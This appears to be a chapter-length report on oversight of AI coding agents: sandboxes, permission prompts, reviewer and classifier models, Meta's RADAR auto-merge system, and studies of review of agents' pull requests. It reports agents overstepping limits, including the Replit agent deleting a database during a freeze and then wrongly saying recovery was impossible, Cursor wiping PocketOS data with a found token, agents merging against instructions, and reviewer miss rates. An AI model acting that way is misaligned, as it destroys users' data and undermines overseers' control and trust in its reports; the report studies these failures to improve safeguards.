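These limits have gaps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 52 of them, rules failed because they checked a command's text instead of its effects. For example, an ordinary command to build a program can also run a malicious script hidden in a package the program uses.

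Poorly fitted sandboxes contributed to the problems described in 41 reports. A sandbox may block legitimate work, such as running tests, so the tool offers to run the command again outside it. After enough of these offers, people turn the sandbox off. Even a working sandbox doesn't stop an agent from deleting project files it has permission to edit. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved some permanent loss. Because the reports are public complaints, they show how limits fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

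### When an agent asks to leave its sandbox

Suppose Codex is working on an online shop and needs to download exchange rates from a website it hasn't used before. By default, it can read files, edit the project and run local commands, but it has no network access. The request then goes through four steps.

1. Codex asks to run the download command outside the sandbox.
2. The software checks its rules. If one of them allows or forbids the command, that settles the matter.
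3. Otherwise, the request goes to an approver, traditionally the person who set the task. That person can approve this one command or all commands of the same type for the session.
4. If the approver agrees, the command runs. If not, Codex has to find another way or stop.

Approving a whole type of command saves time, but it may allow more than the person intended. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people's permission decisions depend on the risk of the action, whether it fits the task and where the agent is running. Someone who approves ten downloads in a row may be tired, so the researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

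They also recommend letting people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If the shop's owner only answers "no", Codex can't tell whether the owner would accept rates from another source, such as a central bank, or doesn't want live rates at all.

### Why people approve almost everything

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

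An experiment for Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 percent of these requests. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. But the testers worked in a test environment, so they had much less to lose than an engineer whose own database is at risk.

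People did better in a shorter experiment with more frequent problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that handled everyday tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Based on Yan's figures, people who approved each action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones. People probably stay alert more easily when more than a third of the requests are bad than when nearly all of them are routine, as in most coding sessions.

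Asking people to set rules in advance didn't solve the problem. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They let 148 excessive actions through, including 133 that they approved when prompted. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had no rules and decided on each action separately.

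Developers often set permission rules that are too broad. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing certain shell commands, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Frequent prompts can therefore lead to less oversight than a few would.

### Replacing the person with a reviewing agent

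*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which a second AI agent answers the requests in place of the person in the third step above. The sandbox stays the same. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects of the action. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate from the main agent because the main agent is trying to finish a task and may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle.

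When the reviewer refuses a request, it gives a reason, and the main agent must find a safer method or ask the user. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent's current turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

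| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, people received three approval requests, compared with the 720 they would have received with manual approval. The proportions depend on the kind of work and how much the sandbox allows, so another company could get very different numbers.

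Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode, Claude can read files and edit the project without review, while a model called a classifier decides whether to block most shell commands and all other actions. A fast first check wrongly flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second check reviews the flagged actions and reduces that rate to 0.4 percent.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence it to approve an action. OpenAI's reviewer receives the main agent's messages to the user, but not its hidden reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, giving the classifier explanations and the results of earlier commands made it worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. In one such case, a user said "cancel my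 job," and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. By November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Both companies have measured how often their reviewers miss a dangerous action.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Missed |
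|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Invented overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Invented attacks through instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 0.7% |
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |

The tests are too different to rank the two products. The last row does compare auto mode directly with human testers, and auto mode did far better. It stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and adding the testers' judgment would have stopped only six more.

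Reviewers of this kind can be evaded, and neither company presents its own as a guarantee of safety.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Auto-review approves about 99 percent of requests, so it rarely interrupts the work. The approval rate doesn't show whether it refuses the right requests, because a reviewer that refused about 1 percent at random would have the same rate.

Suppose all seven refused actions in OpenAI's illustration were harmful. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful requests, it probably approved about one more by mistake, compared with about seven more if it catches only half. The approval rate is 99 percent in both cases, so somebody has to examine approved actions to find the harmful ones it missed.

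Anthropic's 52 real cases are useful evidence, but they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the kinds of actions in the set could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily consented to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared copy of the code.

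Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The difference favors auto mode, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions, most of which the system presumably never flagged.

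Auto-review doesn't check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's figures don't show whether any of them did harm. An agent can write an incorrect refund rule there without requesting permission to act outside the sandbox, which leaves testing or code review to catch the error.

Zhong and colleagues propose making an agent's file changes reversible instead of asking the user about each one. Their system, YoloFS, holds the changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, with fewer interruptions. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject it in the other three. YoloFS wouldn't help after an agent had leaked a password or deleted something on another company's server.

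Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The paid testers' results suggest that such reviews will work only if the reviewer knows the system and isn't also answering dozens of routine prompts.

### Damage to live systems

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order in capital letters eleven times. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to it because the test and live versions of the app shared one database.

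The agent then wrongly said recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads only a copy of it. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database can still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this safeguard depends on the user reading the warning.

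Amazon disputes the cause of a 13-hour outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it caused the outage when it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

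Amazon blamed "user error" in setting up access and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one region. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon denied that this outage affected its cloud business, AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

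The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. An engineer's permissions may have been too broad, and an agent may have used them badly. Requiring a second person's approval addresses both problems, as long as that person reads the request.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent used a credential it had found to delete a company's live database and the backups stored with it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies.

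In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found a Railway access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Abdelwahab blames the agent's loose interpretation of its task, but also accepts that Railway's design made it easy to create such a broad token.

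Railway recovered the data. People who deleted data through its website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by other software took effect immediately. Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and is reconsidering how it presents the choice of tokens. The delay is probably the more reliable fix, because it works even when a customer gives an agent too much access.

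### Written bans and enforced limits

Lemkin's warnings were instructions that nothing in the system enforced. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes what happened on one project before and after a server enforced such an instruction. Duncan Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, a software project in which agents helped write 1,551 of the first 2,364 commits. He had written in the agents' instruction file that they must never merge, but an agent merged a change on September 24, 2026. Four days later, he removed the agents' permission to merge on the server, and as of mid-November no agent had merged since.

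Whelk also has a rule against writing comments in the code, but it remained only a written instruction, and agents added about 1,200 comments in seven weeks. Grazier's explanation is that an agent can usually find a good local reason for an exception. The comparison with merging isn't entirely fair, because an agent can add a comment in almost every file and has far fewer opportunities to merge. But the server refuses every attempt, however good the agent's reason seems.

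An agent may also lose an instruction. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the instruction was no longer in the material available to the model, so even a better model could not have followed it. This can happen when the software shortens the record of a long session.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested written rules alongside a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service, with permission prompts off. Agents behind the gate tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped every attempt. Without the gate, and with a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a setup mistake, the rules file was never the service's only protection, so the study can't show how well the rules would have worked alone.

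The rules may have had some effect. Dhuri built one of the boundaries into five small projects, each with an access token that the agent wasn't supposed to use. Without the rules, one agent used the token in all five projects. With them, it made only one attempt, using an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate blocked it.

The rules also caused a problem when two of them conflicted. One required agents to do exactly what the task called for. Another required them to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The tasks hadn't called for these keys. Three agents left them out, while Codex added them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The tests followed Dhuri's view of which rule should take priority, so an engineer who wanted the keys might have preferred Codex's work.

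A server can enforce a limit only if it can detect a violation. It can easily detect that an agent's account is trying to merge, but not that a refund rule contradicts a contract. Grazier now writes an automated check for any working practice he cares about and leaves the rest to the agents. He also makes certain decisions himself, including which task comes next and when a task is done.

Enforcement also has to cover other ways an agent could get the same result. The PocketOS agent found a more powerful token, and the Anthropic agent that couldn't deploy a fix asked another agent to do it. Even a complete set of limits slows work if a person must make every reserved decision. At Whelk, the amount of code that can merge in a day depends on how much Grazier can read carefully.

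## Automatic approval and merging of low-risk changes

Meta uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to approve and merge some code changes that nobody has read, so the amount of code that can merge no longer depends only on how much people can read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's rules and reports what happened to more than half a million changes.

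### Why Meta built RADAR

Over one year, the number of changes per developer per month at Meta rose by 51 percent, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of that rise to agents. Changes merged by a person also got longer, with significant lines of code per change rising by 105.9 percent. If both figures cover roughly the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code for others to review (1.51 × 2.06). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

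RADAR is meant to find the changes that people don't need to read, so that reviewers have more time for the rest. It builds on a risk score that Meta first developed to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when a company otherwise stops merging.

### One change on its way through

Meta's coding agent RACER works from runbooks, which are prompts written in advance for one type of job, such as deleting unused code or moving to a new framework. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without human revisions.

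RADAR checks the runbook before it considers the deletion. Over the past 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents, with few reverts or human rejections. Enough of them must also have merged to judge the runbook's reliability. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test," because it doesn't want agents changing the test infrastructure without human oversight.

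A runbook is a prompt, so its results depend on the model that carries it out. This makes a clean record weaker evidence for a runbook than for a script that always does the same thing. If Meta switches to a new model without restarting the 60-day count, the record will include the old model's results.

Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for runbooks with established safety records. Meta uses the caps to stop one runbook from flooding the merge queue. They also limit the damage a faulty runbook can do before somebody notices.

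Next, RADAR rules out the deletion if it touches open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. A new refund rule might well fail this check, however safe it looked.

Next, a machine learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and Meta ranks changes by this risk score. A threshold of P20 admits only the lowest-risk 20 percent of changes, and P50 admits the lowest-risk half. The deletion normally has to meet P20, but it only has to meet P50 if its runbook is on a list of those with strong safety records. The percentile shows only how risky the change looks compared with others at Meta, not how often such changes cause incidents.

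A language model then reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as removing dead code, adding tests or changing the formatting, and for signs of risk, such as a logic error, a security hole or a high complexity rating. To approve the deletion, it must place every part in a safe category, find no sign of risk and rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10. The confidence threshold is useful only if changes rated 8 are safer than changes rated 6, and Adams and colleagues don't report whether they are. They also write that the model judges whether changes to a program's behavior are correct and low-risk enough to skip human review, so RADAR can merge more than cleanup edits.

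After the final automated checks, the deletion waits for a set time, during which a human reviewer can still reject it. This is the third of the five degrees of authority, action after a delay. However, RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, and nobody can look through that many to check whether one is theirs. For most changes, this is probably closer to the fifth degree, no review at all. It would be useful to know how often anyone objects during the delay, but the study doesn't report it.

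A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

### Other sources, other thresholds

RADAR's rules depend on where a change comes from.

| Source | Usual threshold | Does a model read each change? | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with fixed rules | None | No | They approve the script once |
| Script that uses a language model | P20 | Yes | They approve the script's setup |
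| RACER runbook | P20 | Yes | They can object during the delay |
| RACER runbook with a strong record | P50 | Yes | They can object during the delay |
| Human author | P5 | Yes | They review after the merge, unless RADAR waives it |

Approving a fixed script once makes sense because people can predict what it will do. When a language model writes the edits, each one may differ, so approving the script is no longer enough to show that the edits are safe.

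People face the strictest risk threshold. An author must have an eligible job or have made more than 10 changes in the past year, and must have an associated on-call rotation (the schedule of engineers who respond when something breaks). Interns must also have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If the change also passes the content checks, the risk threshold and the model's review, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

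Trusting agents with riskier changes than people is reasonable because a runbook does one narrow job over and over, so Meta can measure its record, while an engineer might change anything. A lot of agents' work also goes through the human route, since an engineer can have an agent write the code and then submit it under their own name.

Parts of Meta can choose their own thresholds. Adams and colleagues describe one organization within the company, OrgA, inconsistently. They write in one passage that OrgA uses P20 and P50 for automated changes, and in another that it effectively bypasses the risk score for these changes and relies on the model that reads the code. If the second description is right, approval there depends much more on a single model's judgment than the full sequence of checks suggests.

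### How much safer were the merged changes?

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The revert rate was a third of the rate for other changes, and the production incident rate was a fiftieth. These lower rates don't show that skipping human review was safe, because RADAR selected the changes least likely to cause trouble.

To illustrate their risk score, Adams and colleagues give an example that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company uses such a score on 10,000 changes, 50 of which would cause incidents.

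| Group | Changes | Would cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 20 | 0.22% |

The flagged changes are 13.5 times as risky as the rest before any review. If people review every flagged change and prevent half of the incidents those changes would have caused, while the other 9,000 merge unread, the flagged group still has an incident rate of 1.5 percent, nearly seven times that of the unread group. As with change advisory boards, comparing only the two rates would make human review look harmful, even though it prevented 15 incidents.

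Selection of safer changes probably accounts for much of the fiftyfold difference. If a company automatically merged the safest half of its changes, that half would have to contain just under 2 percent of all incidents for selection alone to explain the gap. A risk score would be unlikely to separate changes that well by itself, but RADAR also excludes sensitive code, blocks runbooks with bad records and favors types of edit that seldom break anything.

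The smaller difference in reverts fits this explanation. Meta built the score mainly to predict incidents, so choosing changes by score should reduce incidents more than reverts. People also revert changes for reasons largely unrelated to danger, sometimes as a precaution.

Meta calculated its revert and incident rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it didn't merge. If every revert and incident came from changes RADAR merged, the rates per merged change would be about 61 percent higher. The revert rate would be slightly more than half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. The correction may be smaller, because some of the changes RADAR turned down were presumably merged later, after a person approved them.

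In response to the worry about missing reviewers, Adams and colleagues report that experts examined every incident by hand and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer." The wording is ambiguous, but presumably means that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, reviewing those changes would have taken time without preventing an incident. The experts' hindsight, if anything, strengthens this argument, because a fault usually looks easier to spot once its effects are known.

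The strength of the reply depends on the number of incidents, but the study gives only ratios. If reviewers would catch 30 percent of such faults, then with five incidents there is about a one in six chance that the experts would find none a reviewer would have caught. With 20 incidents, the chance is less than one in a thousand. The experts were also judging hypothetical reviews, and their finding doesn't cover reverted changes or faults nobody has noticed yet.

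Meta also relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31 percent of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without making the system less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and their safety figures cover all 535,290 changes together. Because those figures include the safest quarter, they could hide a problem among the changes ranked between P25 and P50, which the new threshold let in. Meta would need the incident rate for that group to judge the decision.

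RADAR almost certainly saves time, but one of the reported figures can't be literally correct. The study reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, but a 100 percent reduction would bring that time to zero. Perhaps changes reviewed by people took 330 percent longer, which would mean RADAR cut the time by about 77 percent. The median time that changes spent waiting for review and under review fell by a more believable 35 percent. Both comparisons have the same selection problem as the safety figures, because easy changes would probably have moved faster anyway.

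### Who draws the line at other companies

Vercel, a web hosting company, used to require a person's approval for every pull request in the repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. By April 2026, an agent was reviewing and merging 58 percent of them without a human reviewer, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

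A classifier at Vercel decides which changes need human review. It must quote lines from the change before rating the risk, which keeps it from relying on a reassuring title. If it finds no evidence of risk in the code, it rates the change low-risk. That rule works for a small color change, but a line of code that breaks a contract may look ordinary. Vercel tuned the classifier to err on the side of caution, and it rated 92 percent of security changes and 93 percent of data integrity changes as high-risk. The remaining 7 or 8 percent could be harmless edits to sensitive code or dangerous changes that the classifier missed.

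Ona, which sells coding agents, uses an automated check to decide which changes are low-risk instead of letting engineers classify their own. According to Stark, the company spent two weeks tracking pull requests on which the human reviewer added nothing beyond approval. Most were small, passed their tests and didn't touch infrastructure or sensitive areas, so Ona wrote a policy that lets its agent approve changes like these. Tracking such pull requests is an easy way to find candidates for automatic approval, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers read the changes carefully and found them sound or didn't read them at all.

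PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library that began at Meta, plans its own version of RADAR, but only for changes by maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files concerned (PyTorch, 2026). Pull requests from anyone else would still need a person's approval, however trivial the change. The stated aim is to remove friction from changes that are already easy to review without relaxing PyTorch's standard for merging. However, a maintainer who previously needed a colleague's approval could merge with automated approval instead, reducing the number of people who have agreed to the change from two to one.

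GitHub lets its customers' administrators decide whether Copilot can approve pull requests. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this assessment alone doesn't count toward the merge requirements. An enterprise can forbid Copilot's approvals everywhere or leave the decision to its organizations, which can in turn leave it to individual repositories. GitHub says new commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. Without that rule, an agent could get a harmless change approved and then add other changes to it.

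A few days before the September announcement, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. The announcement makes no exception for those pull requests. An administrator may therefore be able to let Copilot approve its own work, and a company that wants separation of duties should check its settings before turning approvals on.

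Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched on November 23, 2026, has three agents. One reviews pull requests, and another, PR Steward, fixes problems but leaves approving and merging to the team. The third, Claude Approvals, applies a policy that the team keeps in a file in its repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the policy can let Claude approve routine changes, require a certain number of people to approve others, and specify whether the author counts as one of them. Osmani points out that the rules on the main branch still apply.

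It matters whether the author counts as the one person the policy requires, because if an engineer who asks Claude for a change can fill that role, nobody else has to look at the change. The policy file, like the agents' shared instructions, should change only with the consent of someone other than the person editing it.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says that a code owner at Anthropic manually reviews every change to the core of Claude Code, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. In the outer layers, Claude's review is increasingly the only one. The team took more than six months to reach this point, ending human review of particular files once Claude seemed to catch every issue in them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of tests for future versions of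 the reviewer.

Elsewhere at Anthropic, entire codebases require strict human approval, according to Clinton. Fung wants legal colleagues to judge legal risk and specialists to review security-sensitive code, but expects the decisions reserved for people to change as models improve. The company's advice to customers in *AI in the PR review loop* is stricter than the Claude Code team's own practice. It recommends giving every path a human owner and keeping owners' credentials away from agents. An agent with those credentials could approve its own work, and the record would show the owner's name.

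The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks reverts and incidents to check that it isn't shifting work from reviewers to the people who fix failures. Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. The number of reverts may still have risen, since doubling the total and cutting the share by 40 percent would produce 20 percent more reverts. The falling share is encouraging, but the models, the tests and the mix of work may all have changed over the same period.

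Clinton gives a similar example from the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19 percent of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent. This is also a comparison over time, so it doesn't show what would have happened if people had reviewed those pull requests.

Another objection to Anthropic's process is that Claude writes most of the code and also does all the automated reviewing. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) examined 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had passed it, and counted 29 with a serious bug. Clinton argues that Anthropic's reviewing agents don't share blind spots because each has a narrow focus. The narrow focus probably helps, but the agents could still share weaknesses that come from the underlying model. The 51 cases come from one developer's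 logs, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. A company that allows automatic merging could test this by sending the same changes to both a fresh Claude reviewer and another model.

### Testing whether automatic approval is safe

Companies often start by having the agent post decisions that have no effect. Claude Ship has an observe mode, in which Claude posts its decision but approves nothing, and Anthropic suggests enforcing the policy once Claude's decisions match those of the team's reviewers. This is a sensible first step, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading. If people approve 95 of every 100 changes, an agent that approves everything agrees with them 95 percent of the time. The team should look mainly at the five changes that people rejected. It should also test the agent with deliberately faulty changes, as Anthropic's security staff do when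 they try to get malicious code past new reviewing agents.

A randomized trial would give much better evidence. After RADAR marks a change as eligible to merge, Meta could decide at random whether a person must review it first. The two groups would be equally risky on average, so a lower rate of incidents or reverts in the reviewed group could be attributed to human review rather than to how RADAR selected the changes.

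The trial would have to be large. Suppose that 0.2 percent of eligible changes are harmful and that reviewers catch 30 percent of those. Meta would need about 74,000 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes per change, reviewing one group would take more than 6,000 hours. If only 0.02 percent of eligible changes were harmful, each group would need about 740,000 changes, more than RADAR had reviewed in total. Few companies other than Meta could attempt a trial of this size.

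A smaller company could skip the comparison group and have people carefully review a random sample of eligible changes, recording the share with a harmful fault that nothing else had caught. At the earlier figures of $50,000 per harmful change and $30 per review, reviews pay for themselves if that share is above 0.06 percent. If reviewers read 5,000 changes and found no such faults, the company could be about 95 percent confident that the true share was below 0.06 percent. Reviewing that sample would cost $150,000.

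Sampling only works if the reviewers really read the code. They shouldn't know that the system has already passed the changes, or they may relax. The company should also mix in some changes with known faults to measure how many the reviewers catch. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether 5,000 approvals meant that the changes were safe or that the reviewers were careless. Sampling can't reveal the faults that reviewers miss, so the company would still have to watch for incidents.

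The main benefit Meta hopes for is that reviewers will have more time and so review risky code better. Randomizing individual changes doesn't measure this. A company would have to turn on automatic approval for some randomly chosen teams, leave it off for others, and compare incidents across everything the teams merged. If the teams with automatic approval had fewer incidents overall, the policy could be worthwhile even though it let through a few faults that a person would have caught.

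Meta could also run its other checks on changes just below and just above its threshold, then compare the ones that pass. Changes at the 49th and 51st percentiles are almost equally risky, but under a P50 rule only the first can merge without a person. The result wouldn't apply to much safer or much riskier changes, but it would help Meta decide whether to move the threshold.

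## How people review agents' pull requests

Companies choose which figures about their own agents to publish, but anyone can read the history of a public pull request on GitHub. Researchers have collected many of these histories to find out who reviews agents' work and how much of it projects accept. Their findings vary widely, partly because it is hard to tell which pull requests an agent wrote and whether anyone read them.

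### Finding the pull requests that agents wrote

Most of this research uses AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. One release contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It also includes comments and reviews for the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with over 100 stars, which users give to projects that interest them. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a later version with 2.7 million pull requests.

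Researchers recognize an agent's work by the marks it leaves. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, gives exact rules for pull requests that AIDev hasn't labeled. A pull request counts as an agent's if any of these is true:

- An agent's own account, such as Copilot's or Devin's, opened it.
- The name of its branch, the separate copy of the code that holds the change, starts with an agent's name, as in `codex/`.
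- Its description contains a link to a Codex task or the signature "Generated with Claude Code."

The rules for detecting agents' pull requests work best for agents with their own accounts. Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor open pull requests under the developer's account. In Farrag's data, pull requests from these three tools received 53 percent of the review comments on agents' work. If a developer turns off the agent's signature and renames the branch, the agent's work looks like a person's. Farrag therefore describes the human group as pull requests without detected agent markers.

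These marks go missing inside companies too. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, describes one of its heaviest Claude Code users, who ran 22 sessions in 30 days. The code's history attributed none of the work to AI because a setting had removed Claude's name. It is easier to correct a human comparison group that includes agents' pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests after finding that automated agents had created them, leaving 5,574 in their comparison.

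The public record also leaves out private code, which is most of what companies write, and any review that leaves no trace. If a maintainer (someone who runs an open-source project) studies a change for an hour and merges it without comment, its history may look the same as if nobody had read it.

### People take part equally often but comment less

Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories.

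| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed ones with only AI reviewers | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed ones with only human reviewers | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed ones with both | 34% | 22% |
| Any recorded human review, out of all | 30% | 31% |

People took part in reviewing almost the same share of both groups of pull requests, so the 8 and 25 percent don't mean that people ignore agents' work. The figures differ because when a person reviewed an agent's pull request, an AI reviewer had usually commented too.

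About 26 percent of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling Copilot to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on pull requests written by people. Such an instruction doesn't necessarily mean less scrutiny, because someone who tells an agent to fix a fault may have found it by reading the code.

But even leaving out instructions to agents and other automated tools, people also wrote fewer comments on agents' pull requests. Duma and colleagues' figures work out to about 1.4 of these human comments on each human-reviewed pull request from an agent, and 2.4 on each one from a person. Those counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me). The study didn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes, so reviewers may have had less to discuss in agents' pull requests.

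Some review comments supply knowledge of the project that the change doesn't contain. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent wrote documentation that used one function, and the reviewer recommended another from a file the change didn't touch. Farrag's software found references like this to code outside the change in 6.5 percent of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests. The true share is probably higher, because the software misses many references. Such references were more common in larger repositories, but Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people.

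### Why the studies report different review rates

Suppose Ana asks Copilot to change the refund page, reads the result carefully and approves it. Copilot's account opened the pull request, so GitHub records an approval by someone other than the author. If she uses Claude Code instead, the pull request is normally in her own name, so the record will show no review even if she reads the change just as carefully before merging it.

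Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. In their GitHub data, 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests were examined only by that developer, and the corresponding figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 percent. Because the result depended on this choice and the trends alone couldn't explain what was happening, Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 articles and Reddit threads.

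Either definition can be right, depending on the question. Ana should count as a reviewer if the question is whether anyone read the code, but as the author if it is whether the project keeps duties separate, because nobody else has looked at the work she asked for.

Other choices matter as much. The table shows the share of agents' pull requests that received no review under several definitions. The first four rows use data from Duma and colleagues, the next two from Agarwal and colleagues, and the last from Qi and colleagues.

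| Sample | What was missing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All popular repositories in AIDev | Any review, human or AI | 61% |
| All popular repositories in AIDev | Human review | 84% |
| Repositories that also had people's pull requests | Any review, human or AI | 29% |
| Repositories that also had people's pull requests | Human review | 70% |
| Merged pull requests, mid-2025 | Human review | Over 50% |
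| Merged pull requests, early 2026 | Human review | Approaching 14% |
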